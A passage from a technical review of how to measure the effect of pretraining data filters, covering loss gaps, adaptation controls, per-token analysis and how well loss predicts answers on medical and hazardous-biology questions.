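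One novel's worth of articles can't contain much of medicine, so it is tempting to conclude that the 0.21-nat gap was nearly all genre. The results on medical questions seem to support this. Glarou and Jaggi tested their three smaller sizes at the point where each filtered model first matched its twin's PubMed loss. The table gives each filtered model's loss on correct answers minus that of the unadapted twin. (The first column differs slightly from the figures given earlier, which were averages over several checkpoints.)

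| Parameters | Medicine, before | Medicine, after | Biology, before | Biology, after | General, before | General, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.36 | 1.39 | 0.43 | 0.59 | -0.02 | 0.11 |
| 224 million | 1.26 | 1.32 | 0.30 | 0.47 | -0.11 | 0.00 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 1.54 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The filtered models had caught up with their twins on PubMed articles but were no closer to them on medical questions, where their losses on the answers had risen slightly. Some of that rise is probably a side effect of the adaptation, since training only on journal articles makes a model worse at predicting short exam answers, and losses on general questions also rose by about 0.1. Allowing for this, the two smaller models may have improved by 0.05 to 0.10 nats on medical answers, which is little compared with their original gap of 1.3 nats.

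These results establish that two models can have the same loss on medical articles while one of them knows much less medicine. They do not establish that the original gap consisted of style, because only the filtered model had the extra training. The twin had learned from web pages too, and it would also have improved with some practice on journal articles. Let $r_f$ be the amount by which adaptation lowers the filtered model's loss and $r_u$ the amount by which the same adaptation would lower the twin's. The gap after adapting both is

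$$\Delta L_{\text{after}} = \Delta L_{\text{before}} - (r_f - r_u)$$

At the point where the filtered model reaches the unadapted twin's loss, $r_f$ equals the original gap, so the formula reduces to

$$\Delta L_{\text{after}} = r_u$$

The remaining gap therefore equals the amount by which the twin's loss would have fallen. If it would have fallen by only 0.02 nats, nearly all of the 0.21-nat gap came from style or something else that a model can learn quickly. If it would have fallen by 0.15, most of the gap would remain, and the filtered model would have made up for its missing medical knowledge by getting better at journal prose. Without a figure for the twin, the result is compatible with either account.

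The experiment does show how much familiarity with a genre and its common words can lower loss. Exposure to a small amount of text lowered the filtered model's loss by as much as the filter had raised its loss on PubMed. Differences in style could therefore produce a gap of 0.2 nats, and a study that reports such a gap without a matched control has not shown that the filter removed much knowledge.

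To settle whether a higher loss reflects missing knowledge or unfamiliar style, researchers would give the filtered model and its unfiltered twin the same adaptation text in the same order and measure the gap in their losses at several points. They should also track the loss on unrelated text, because further training can disturb abilities it doesn't target. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered 650-million-parameter model further on viral proteins until it matched its twin, its loss on non-viral proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. Filtering had changed that loss by at most 0.008 nats.

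Adapting the model to harmless papers from the same journals may close part of the gap by teaching knowledge as well as style, because those papers share some vocabulary and facts with the hazardous ones. The remaining gap would then underestimate the missing knowledge, for the same reason that a neighbouring subject makes the difference in differences too low.

### Gaps that come from the method

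Adaptation also helps detect losses that a method has produced artificially. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to their filtered models. RMU scrambles a finished model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. At 521 million parameters, it raised the PubMed gap from 0.23 to 3.28 nats. On medical questions, the model's loss exceeded its unfiltered twin's by 5.35 nats, compared with 1.37 nats with filtering alone.

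Once both models had trained on enough PubMed text to match the twin's PubMed loss, their losses on medical questions were 1.63 with RMU and 1.54 without it, so RMU's extra loss had shrunk from 4 nats to 0.09. RMU had mostly disrupted the model's output and removed little knowledge that the filter hadn't already kept out, although it looked far stronger than the filter when judged by loss before adaptation.

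Some losses are too high for missing knowledge to explain. A model that knows nothing and assigns equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. One variant of Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method, which trains a model to predict medical documents badly, raised the loss on biology abstracts by 25.6 nats. An increase that large is possible only if the model gives the correct tokens much less probability than a blind guess would. The same variant raised the loss on PubMed by 11 nats, but nearly all of its extra medical loss relative to the standard version disappeared almost as soon as further training on medical text began.

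The same comparison is relevant to Rathi and Radford's worry about masking. Glarou and Jaggi also trained models with token removal, which, like masking, never rewards a model for predicting a medical word. If these models' loss was higher only because they had learned to avoid those words, brief training on PubMed should have erased the difference, as it did with RMU. Before that training, their loss on medical answers was 1.0 to 1.3 nats higher than that of the document-filtered models. When both kinds had reached the twin's PubMed loss, the gap was still 0.75 to 0.97 nats. The training removed between a quarter and a little over a third of the gap, so most of token removal's advantage over document filtering was probably not an artefact of masking. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, but the pattern was the same at all three sizes they tested in this way.

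## Which tokens and documents produce the gap?

A loss gap is an average over tokens, so very different patterns can produce the same gap. Suppose 5% of the tokens in a withheld corpus depend on knowledge that the filter removed, and the filtered model gives each of them about 30% as much probability as an otherwise identical unfiltered model does. Its loss on those tokens is then 1.2 nats higher, and if the other tokens are unaffected, the gap is 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06 nats. The gap would be the same if the filtered model were unfamiliar with the style, having been trained on little scientific prose, and gave every token about 94% as much probability, which raises the loss on each by 0.06 nats.

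Matched texts can help separate these explanations, and so can the losses on individual tokens, which researchers already compute to get the average.

### The difference at each token

The per-token loss difference is the filtered model's loss on a token minus its twin's:

$$\delta_t = \ln p_{\text{unfiltered}}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) - \ln p_{\text{filtered}}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

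Both models see the real text up to that token, so a bad prediction at one word doesn't change what they read before the next. The average of $\delta_t$ over the corpus is the loss gap. If researchers sort the tokens into classes, the gap is the sum of each class's average difference $\bar\delta_k$ times its share of the tokens $w_k$:

$$\Delta L = \sum_k w_k\,\bar\delta_k$$

The example below uses the harmless sentence "Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, and 10 mg a day prevents it" and treats each word as one token. The losses are invented.

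| Word | Class | Unfiltered twin | Filtered model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scurvy | Technical term | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| vitamin | Relation between entities | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| C | Relation between entities | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | Quantity | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| mg | Quantity | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| prevents | Relation between entities | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Other nine words (average) | Function words and other ordinary words | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

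The gap is 0.40 nats, and nine of the fifteen words contribute nothing to it. The higher loss on "Scurvy" may only mean that the word was rare in the filtered data. The higher loss on "vitamin C" is better evidence of a missing fact, because a model could have seen both words on pages about food without learning that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy.

A word's class therefore depends on its place in the sentence. In "a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy", predicting "scurvy" tests knowledge of the relation. A simple program can pick out numbers and function words, but a person or a language model has to read the sentence to separate relations from mere terms.

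Quantities add little to the gap because even the unfiltered twin predicts a token like "10" badly. A class of tokens can matter a lot even when it adds little to the gap, since a dose may be the most useful part of a sentence to someone who wants to act on it.

Once an article has mentioned scurvy, both models can copy the word from earlier in the text, so the first mention is usually better evidence of what they learned in training. If the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, researchers should add up the differences in loss across the pieces, because most of the loss may fall on the first one.

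### Three sentences from Roland and colleagues

In an appendix, Roland and colleagues took three sentences from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics and coloured each token by how far a model's loss on it exceeded the unfiltered baseline's. The large increases were on a few specialised words, such as "viral", "misclassify" and "fission", while the differences on function words and general vocabulary were near zero.

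This is limited evidence about filtering, because Roland and colleagues chose the sentences to illustrate the effect, and all three are short definitions full of technical terms. Their written observations also concern three alternatives to filtering: their own removable modules, small add-on adapters, and an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted subject. The filtered model appears mainly to set the colour scale. A token is fully red if its loss rose by about as much as that of the filtered model's 90th-percentile token in that sentence. Some tokens will therefore be red for the filtered model however small its gap is, and the same shade can represent different increases in loss in different sentences. The contrast within each sentence is still real, because function words would not look white if their loss had risen as much as that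 of the other tokens.

Roland and colleagues say that their aggregate results establish the quantitative claim. Those results are compute ratios calculated from average losses. They show that a gap exists but not that a few tokens produce it, because a uniform rise in loss across tokens could produce the same ratios.

The unlearning method produced the same pattern, even though brief further training reversed most of its effect elsewhere in the study. So a gap on specialised words doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or has only stopped using it, though it does make grammar and layout unlikely explanations.

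Larger measurements suggest that learning a subject changes the loss on a minority of tokens. In *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on about 320,000 test tokens. The loss fell notably on only 26% of them, stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%. The model already knew ordinary English, so the shares would differ for one trained from scratch. They are still relevant here because a filtered model and its unfiltered twin have both learned ordinary English too.

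### Scoring only the tokens that matter

If most tokens carry no information about the subject, researchers can leave them out of the score. Rathi and Radford, for example, removed non-medical tokens from their test texts. To find the medical features in their sparse autoencoder, they had one language model describe each feature and another judge whether the description was medical, and they discarded descriptions that scored poorly in an automatic check. They set the thresholds for labelling a token mostly by looking at the results, and they acknowledge that the labels are somewhat noisy.

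The labels also had to be converted between tokenizers, because the autoencoder's model splits text differently from theirs. When a medical label covered part of one of their own tokens, they labelled the whole token. Because the labels extend across whole phrases, the medical loss still averages the loss on technical terms with the loss on function words.

Work on long texts offers a more selective approach. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, argued that ordinary perplexity is a poor guide to whether a model can use distant parts of a document, because it averages over all tokens and so overlooks the key ones. Their alternative, LongPPL, is the perplexity on tokens that become predictable only with the distant text. A separate reference model finds them. If $\ell^{\text{full}}_t$ is its loss on a token given the whole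 preceding text and $\ell^{\text{short}}_t$ its loss given only the nearby part, the selected tokens are

$$K = \{\,t : \ell^{\text{short}}_t - \ell^{\text{full}}_t > 2 \ \text{ and } \ \ell^{\text{full}}_t < 2\,\}$$

The second condition excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the whole text. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), this version of perplexity correlates well with performance on long-text tasks, but several teams found that ordinary perplexity does not.

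Researchers could adapt the same rule to filters by comparing a reference model trained on the subject with one that wasn't. The rule would select the tokens that training on the subject makes predictable, and researchers would measure the loss gap between the filtered model and its unfiltered twin on those tokens alone.

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, used a control that would also be useful here. They used a reference model to select 1.42% of the tokens in 10,000 government reports as key tokens. They also scored a separate 25.2% that the reference model predicted easily, and predicted better without the distant text than with it. One of the two training schedules they compared produced higher losses on both sets, which suggested a general weakness and not just trouble with long documents. For a filter, the control set could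 be ordinary words from the same medical articles. If the loss on those words rises as much as the loss on medical terms, missing medical knowledge is a poor explanation for the gap.

Qiao and colleagues chose the passages in advance and used the same ones for every model. They matched the passages by character position so that they could also test models with other tokenizers.

Selecting so few tokens makes the score noisier. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found only 3,920 key tokens in 50 documents, one of which had none. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that texts with fewer than 10 key tokens often gave unstable scores, and skipped them. Qiao and colleagues instead pooled the tokens from all documents. This avoids unstable scores for single documents, but it gave a report with 7,127 key tokens over a thousand times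 as much weight as one with 6. In a hazardous corpus, pooling could let a few articles packed with terms determine the result.

Selecting tokens does not always help. When *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared styles of step-by-step reasoning in short texts, two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. LongPPL selects tokens that depend on distant text, which hardly mattered there. A token rule for filters would need to be shown to be more informative than the average loss over all tokens.

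### Choosing tokens after seeing the results

Picking the tokens with the largest $\delta_t$ and attributing the gap to them would find a concentrated gap even if the filter had done nothing. Suppose two models trained on the same data differ on each token only by chance, and the differences are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. The largest 5% would then average about 0.62 nats. Many of those tokens would probably be rare words, since models vary most on words they have seldom seen, so the list might look convincingly technical.

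Choosing the tokens that the unfiltered twin predicts best causes a similar bias. The twin predicts some of these tokens well only by chance, and the filtered model will tend to look worse on them regardless of the filter's effect. The reference model used to choose tokens should therefore not be one of the models under test.

Lin and colleagues selected tokens by a difference in loss, but for training. They subtracted the loss of a reference model, trained on high-quality text, from the loss of the model being trained. They then trained only on the 60% of tokens with the largest difference. Average accuracy on nine maths and science benchmarks was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after training on all tokens. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, also questioned whether every token deserves equal weight in training. Separate benchmarks can show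 whether a choice of training tokens worked, but in a loss evaluation the selected tokens are the test, so nothing outside the selection would reveal a bad choice.

The simplest protection is to choose the classes or the selection rule before running the filtered model. Researchers who want to explore the data first can choose words using one pair of models, then measure the gap on those words with a newly trained pair and different documents. The new pair is necessary because a model that happened to learn "scurvy" badly will predict it badly in new documents too.

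### One family of viruses

An average over documents can likewise obscure which documents produce the gap. In the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained without viral proteins, retroviruses (Retroviridae) account for about 77.5% of the rise in viral loss and the next family for 6.6%, counting only families with at least 20 test proteins. Retroviruses make up 926 of the 5,161 viral test proteins, or 18%. Combined with the published average rise of 0.173 nats, these figures imply that the filter raised the loss by roughly 0.7 nats on retroviral proteins and by only about 0.05 nats on the other viral proteins.

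The effect also occurs mostly outside the viruses that worry biosecurity experts. Maiwald and colleagues defined pathogens of concern as human-infecting viruses on certain export-control and US government lists. The table gives results for the 650-million-parameter model, and each group excludes the groups below it.

| Test group | Proteins | Rise in loss (nats) | Share of total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
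| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified | 1,462 | 0.029 | 6.5% |
| Viruses of animals, plants and fungi | 1,472 | 0.027 | 6.2% |
| Human-infecting viruses | 1,461 | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| Pathogens of concern | 493 | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 273 | 0.008 | 0.3% |

Influenza A is itself a pathogen of concern. The average rise across all 766 proteins in the last two groups is 0.048 nats, well under half the overall average of 0.125.

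The filter removed everything labelled as viral, so it did not miss these proteins. More likely, the unfiltered model had learned less about them than about retroviruses, the family it predicted best, so filtering made less difference. The ESM-2 design also does poorly on viral proteins compared with other protein models. A model that learned more about the pathogens of concern might show a larger gap on them.

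The mutation tests show a similar pattern in the 3-billion-parameter model. Its rank correlation fell by 0.342 on the six sets of measurements for retroviruses and by 0.018 on the nine for the family that includes influenza. The six retroviral sets account for a little over half of the average drop across all 31 sets.

These shares also depend on how the researchers sampled the test proteins. They drew similar numbers from the three broadest groups, but the groups differ greatly in size. Retroviruses are 18% of the viral test proteins but only about 3% of the viral proteins that the filter removed from training. If the test had matched the proportions of the removed proteins, the average rise at 650 million parameters would be at most about 0.07 nats instead of 0.125. Either weighting is acceptable, but neither reflects how dangerous each group is.

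### Weighting subtopics by hazard

A developer who cares about some subtopics more than others can give each one a hazard weight $h_k$, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$\Delta L_{\text{hazard}} = \sum_k h_k\,\Delta L_k$$

Subject experts should set the weights before anyone sees the gaps. Otherwise a developer could, perhaps unintentionally, give more weight to the subtopics where the filter did well.

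Even a weighted average can hide a small gap on a hazardous subtopic. Suppose the pathogens of concern get a weight of 0.5, influenza A 0.3, other human-infecting viruses 0.2 and everything else zero. The weighted rise in the table is then 0.11 nats, and two thirds of it still comes from the other human-infecting viruses, despite their lower weight. A model that lacks information about one agent may still help someone who asks about another, so the smallest gap among the most hazardous subtopics deserves as much attention as the weighted score.

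Small subtopics need enough documents for this to work. If the differences between documents have a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, 20 documents give a standard error of about 0.045, which could easily hide a gap of 0.05 or produce one by chance. Maiwald and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained 650-million-parameter models with narrower filters that removed only some viral families. The filters mainly damaged performance on the removed families, and the largest apparent increases among the retained ones were in families with few test proteins.

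Hazard weights are a matter of judgement, and publishing the gap for each subtopic lets readers apply their own. If this would show a malicious reader which hazardous subject the filter had little effect on, the developer could give the full breakdown to a trusted evaluator and publish gaps only for broader groups of subtopics.

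## Does loss track what a model can answer?

Measuring a filtered model's loss is easier than testing its answers, but it is useful only if loss correlates with how well the model answers. Filtered models with a larger loss gap on hazardous text should answer fewer hazardous questions correctly.

There is good reason to expect loss to track what a model can answer, because a model needs the same fact to continue the sentence "the organ that makes insulin is the" and to answer the question "which organ makes insulin?" But most words in an article aren't the answer to any question that someone would ask, and a model can learn a fact in a form that it can't use in an answer. Researchers therefore need to check the link on models for which they have both losses and answers.

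### Exams in the medical experiment

Rathi and Radford made this comparison with their 1.8-billion-parameter models. They trained each model on about 122,000 general multiple-choice questions so that it would answer in the right format. Then they tested it on MedMCQA (questions from Indian medical entrance exams), MedQA-USMLE (clinical questions from the US medical licensing exam), and the six medical subjects of MMLU.

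The filtered models scored close to chance on both sets of exam questions. On harmless subjects they did about as well as the unfiltered model, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering. So the filters that raised medical loss also removed most of the models' measurable ability to pass a medical exam.

The exams distinguished the filters much less clearly than loss did. Token removal had a compute slowdown more than 200 times that of document filtering when measured by loss. The token-filtered models scored lower than the document-filtered one on the licensing exam and the MMLU subjects, but Rathi and Radford report no such difference on MedMCQA.

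### Free answers

People who want help from a model usually ask open questions, so free-form answers are a more realistic test. Rathi and Radford trained the same models on 460,000 chat examples and gave them questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of health questions that people often search online. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct. Token filtering damaged the answers more than document filtering did, and it also raised loss more.

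The size of the damage is less clear, because Rathi and Radford give two sets of figures. In the text, they say that token filtering made answers 4 times less coherent and relevant and 10 times less correct. In the caption of the chart of these results, they give 3 times for coherence and relevance and up to 20 times for correctness. They don't explain the difference, but "up to" may mean that the higher figure is for the stronger of the two token methods.

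Small grading errors can change ratios like these a lot. Suppose the unfiltered model answers 40% of the questions correctly. A tenfold reduction leaves 4% and a twentyfold reduction leaves 2%, but a judge that wrongly accepted one bad answer in fifty could produce that entire 2%. The order of the filters is more reliable than the sizes of the reductions, although three treatments (no filter, document filtering and token filtering) would fall into the same order by chance one time in six.

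Rathi and Radford printed each model's response to five randomly chosen questions, including how to tell a cold from Covid. The unfiltered model compared symptoms. The document-filtered model also listed some symptoms, but wrote that a cold occurs when the temperature is below 40°F. The token-removal model described a cold as a lack of heat, apparently without connecting the word with an illness.

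Another question was whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected. The document-filtered model wrote fluently about insulin and blood sugar but described a disorder of the pancreas and never mentioned the eyes. A model like this might predict many of the words in an article about diabetes and still give a patient no useful answers.

Some of the drop in correctness probably comes from a general inability to write about health. The token-filtered models' answers also became less coherent, and a model that only has its facts wrong can still write coherently. The filtered models answered ordinary, non-medical requests about as well as the unfiltered model, so the problem was specific to health.

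Free-form answers also depend on whether the model answers or refuses. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions, the token-removal model refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one. A developer who counted correct answers after such training would mistake refusals for a lack of knowledge. Refusals matter much less for loss on an article, because measuring it doesn't involve a request that the model could refuse.

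### Loss as a predictor in ordinary models

Roland and colleagues judged their models by loss alone. They defend this by calling loss "a strong predictor of downstream performance", meaning performance on practical tasks, and citing three studies of that link. They add that loss may not give a complete picture.

The cited studies are about unfiltered models, which get better at most subjects together as they grow. A larger model predicts medical articles better, but it also has better grammar, knows more history and follows instructions more reliably. Its loss on almost any text would therefore predict its score on a medical exam fairly well. A filter breaks this pattern because it makes the model worse at one subject and leaves most others unchanged. The curve that relates loss to exam scores in unfiltered models may not apply to filtered ones.

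The medical results allow a rough check. The document-filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered 330-million-parameter model, which would be too small to do well on the medical benchmarks. If exam scores depended only on medical loss, the filtered model should have done badly on the exams, and it did. The same prediction applies to the token-removal model, whose medical loss matches that of an even smaller unfiltered model. This supports Roland and colleagues, but only weakly, because any model below a certain level of medical knowledge would score close to guessing.

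Loss did not track what filtered models could answer in a stricter test by Glarou and Jaggi. After brief training on journal articles, the filtered models matched their unfiltered counterparts' loss on PubMed but remained far behind on medical questions. Estimating their accuracy from loss, using a curve for unfiltered models, would have wrongly suggested that they had caught up. Loss can also be a poor guide for comparing unrelated models, as the weak correlations across 18 reasoning models showed.

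It would be better to fit the curve to filtered models. A researcher could train a series of models with filters of increasing strength and measure each one's loss and answers. Rathi and Radford came close to this when they trained 521-million-parameter models on data from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. But they measured only loss, because models of that size could not do the exams.

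### Predicting a document without being able to use it

A model can also learn to predict a document well and still fail questions about it. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) examines this in models further trained on a set of documents and then questioned without access to the documents. More passes through the documents lowered perplexity on them, and question accuracy kept improving as perplexity approached one.

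A perplexity of 1 means that the model gives every token a probability of 1, so it can recite the text word for word. Lower loss went with more correct answers, which partly supports using loss. But the models still missed many questions after training on the documents, with scores from 27.6% to 60.2% in the main comparison. Further training on questions and answers raised each score by 3 to 5 percentage points, so the models had learned more from the documents than their earlier answers showed.

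This is less of a problem for a withheld corpus. The models in that study had trained on the documents used to measure perplexity, so they could lower it by memorising sentences. A model can't recite text it has never seen, so if it predicts a new medical article well, it must be applying something it learned elsewhere, though this may be style or vocabulary.

Even so, articles and questions often present facts in different orders. A medical article usually names a disease and then lists its symptoms, whereas a patient has the symptoms and wants to know the disease. A model could predict the symptoms well from the name but still fail to find the name from the symptoms. Loss on articles mostly measures prediction in the order the article was written, so a filter could produce a large loss gap even if neither the filtered model nor its unfiltered twin could answer the patient.

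A model's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers prepare it for the test. Rathi and Radford trained their models to answer multiple-choice questions, which raised accuracy on questions like those in the training set from 23% to 66%. Much of that training used reading exercises with the answer in a passage, so the models mostly learned how to take a test. If the medical models had been tested without this training, even the unfiltered one might have seemed to know no medicine.

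The study of document training also found that as the models' perplexity on the new documents fell, they forgot some of what they had known before, and their accuracy on a separate set of general questions dropped. A lower loss on one collection of text can therefore accompany worse answers on other topics. This is a reason to test a filter with a withheld corpus covering all the hazardous topics that matter, since a model's loss on that corpus may be a poor guide to its answers on topics the corpus leaves out.

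### High loss when the knowledge is still there

The opposite failure occurs with unlearning, which suppresses a subject in a finished model. Rathi and Radford compared their filters with RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. RMU raised the loss on medical text to 10.73 nats, about three times the token-removal model's loss and not far below the 11.5 nats expected from guessing blindly among the tokenizer's roughly 100,000 tokens. By this measure, the model had almost no ability left to read medical text.

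Most of that loss disappeared after a couple of steps of further training on medical articles, while the filtered models' losses fell gradually. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed 13 times less medical text than the token-removal model to match the unfiltered model's loss, and 1.5 times less than the document-filtered model. Its loss had been far higher than either of theirs before this training. A few steps of training can't teach a model medicine, so the RMU model must have kept its medical knowledge.

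A model in such a state can't answer medical questions either, so loss correctly predicts its answers at that moment. Neither loss nor question answering shows that the knowledge is still in the model.

O'Brien and colleagues saw the same thing when they tested models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They compared their filters with circuit breaking, another method that disrupts a finished model's processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking lowered scores more than filtering did. But its effect quickly wore off when they trained the models further on harmless encyclopedia articles, whereas the filtered models' scores did not change. A developer who looked only at the original scores would have chosen the less durable method.

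This is a smaller concern for a model whose developer used only a filter. Ordinary pretraining on filtered data doesn't train the model to suppress knowledge, with the partial exception of token filtering, which trains it to avoid certain words. If a developer used both a filter and an unlearning method, the final model's loss doesn't isolate the filter's effect, so the developer should measure the loss before unlearning.

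### Task loss

Task loss is a compromise between loss on articles and accuracy on questions. It measures how well the model predicts the correct answer to a question, and leaves out how well it predicts the question itself. Suppose there are $M$ questions. If question $i$ has the text $q_i$ and its correct answer $a_i$ is $n_i$ tokens long, the average per token of the answer is

$$L_{\text{task}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{n_i}\ln p(a_i \mid q_i)$$

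Some researchers divide by the number of characters or don't divide at all, so task losses from different studies may not be comparable.

Task loss counts only the tokens in an answer, so it excludes most of the ordinary prose that dilutes a corpus average when loss is measured on whole articles. Unlike accuracy, it can also show a filter's effect in small models.

But task loss ignores the wrong answers. Take the question "Which organ makes insulin?" with three possible answers and these invented losses:

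| Model | "pancreas" | "liver" | "kidney" | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | pancreas |
| Filtered, unused to the names of organs | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | pancreas |
| Filtered, missing the fact | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 | liver |

Both filtered models have a task loss of 3.0 nats, 2 nats above the unfiltered model's. Yet one of them still prefers the right answer by as much as the unfiltered model does, and the other gets the question wrong. To tell them apart, researchers can report the margin as well, which is the loss on the best wrong answer minus the loss on the right one:

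$$m_i = \min_j \ell(b_{ij}) - \ell(a_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss per token on an answer, and $b_{ij}$ are the wrong answers to question $i$. The margin is 1.5 nats for both the unfiltered model and the model unfamiliar with the names, but -0.4 nats for the model missing the fact. In very small models, though, the margin is no more informative than accuracy.

Task loss also depends on how the answer key is worded. If the key says "myocardial infarction", a model that would answer "heart attack" gets a high task loss even though its answer is also correct. Filtering probably makes this problem worse, since it removes technical terms more thoroughly than everyday ones. Summing the probabilities of several acceptable wordings would help.

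Task loss also doesn't distinguish suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge. The table gives Glarou and Jaggi's results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The figures for medicine, biology and general subjects are increases in task loss over the unfiltered twin. The last column gives the amount of PubMed text each model needed to match the twin's PubMed loss, relative to the amount the document-filtered model needed.

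| Method | Medicine | Biology | General | PubMed text needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 20.4 |

RMU has the highest medical task loss, but token filtering was more durable, and suppression during pretraining lasted nearly 14 times as long. A developer selecting for the highest task loss would therefore have chosen one of the less durable methods.

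The results are more encouraging for the two methods that only filter. Token filtering had a higher medical task loss than document filtering at all four model sizes, just as it had a higher loss on medical articles in Rathi and Radford's experiment. Since another team trained these models with its own document classifier, this is better evidence that the order is real than the free answers alone. Token filtering also seems to have had a drawback, because it raised the task loss on biology more than twice as much as document filtering did at this size.

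### One filter, two ways of asking

Accuracy also depends on how the test presents the question, which complicates any claim that loss tracks accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues tested their 6.9-billion-parameter models on hazardous-biology questions from WMDP in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the prompt included the question and all four options. In the cloze test, the prompt included only the question, and the researchers measured the probability the model gave each option, adjusted for length. They counted the option with the highest adjusted probability as the model's answer. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

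Training had two stages, the first on 500 billion tokens of web text and the second on 50 billion tokens with more science and question-and-answer text. In each stage, the filter removed either every document that the blocklist caught or only those that a classifier also flagged as harmful.

| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
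| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% |

With the blocklist in both stages, the filter removed about 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on multiple choice. On the cloze test, it removed all of it. The same model therefore seems either to have kept more than half of its hazardous knowledge or to have none left. (The two tests use overlapping but different sets of questions, 868 for multiple choice and 1,076 for cloze, so the format may not explain the whole difference.)

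One explanation is that the options help. A model that could never have produced the answer may still pick it out, or rule out the other options with ordinary biology. The cloze test is closer to loss on running text, since both measure the probability of words that the model hasn't been shown. A loss gap will therefore probably track cloze scores better than multiple-choice scores. The cloze test is also closer to answering an open question, but multiple choice is the better guide if the person asking already has a few candidate answers and wants to know which is right.

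Neither test can rank the four filters. The filter with the lowest multiple-choice score has the highest cloze score, and the differences are small. With 868 questions, a score of 35% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so a range from 34.0% to 36.8% could easily be chance. Scores for the same model also vary a little between tables in the paper. The model with the blocklist in both stages has 35.4% in one and 34.7% in another. If the filters had clearly different losses on hazardous text, these scores could not confirm or refute that difference.

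O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions from the multiple-choice set because three other language models all answered them correctly from the options alone. On those questions, their unfiltered model scored 73% and the model with the blocklist in both stages scored 49%. Filtering therefore removed about half of the model's advantage over random guessing, much the same proportion as on the remaining questions. Even guessing from the options seems to require some knowledge of the subject, so a lower score on guessable questions is some evidence of lost knowledge. But it doesn't show whether the model could have answered the question itself.

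They also checked whether the filtered models were simply worse at taking tests. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 general multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist caught. Both improved by about 2 percentage points on the hazardous questions, so the difference between them stayed at almost 10 points. Lack of practice with multiple-choice questions therefore did not explain the filtered model's lower score.

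One of their failed experiments shows that a model's answers can also mislead. They added false documents about hazardous biology to the final stage of training, expecting this to make a filtered model even more ignorant, but its scores on the hazardous questions often went up. They suspect that the biology-like text made the model better at guessing. The same documents might also have lowered its loss on real biology papers by making it familiar with their style and vocabulary, in which case loss and accuracy would both have overstated what the model knew.

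### When the answer is in the prompt

A filter controls what a model learns in training, but not the text people give it afterwards. To test the effect of such text, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert, but trivial for one who had the abstract. The researchers tested the models on the questions twice, once without the abstracts and once with them.

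The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. The filter was designed to leave general reading ability intact, so, as expected, they could find the answer in a passage about a subject filtered out of their training data. Models with circuit breaking did much worse, because that method interferes with how a model processes hazardous text wherever the text comes from.

A large loss gap therefore shows at most what a model can answer from memory. How much that matters depends on how easy the information is to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can supply it, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model may add little. The model would add more if the documents were available but too technical for the person to understand.

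Loss on a long article partly reflects this reading ability. By the middle of a paper, the model has seen the title, the abstract and probably the definitions of the main terms, and can use them to predict what comes next. The filtered model may therefore start far behind its twin and then partly catch up. Researchers can check by reporting the loss gap separately for the beginning and the rest of each document. A shrinking gap would suggest that the filtered model is making up for missing knowledge with what it has just read. In that case, the average gap over the whole article would understate how much less the filtered model knows from training.

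## How should loss be used to choose between filters?

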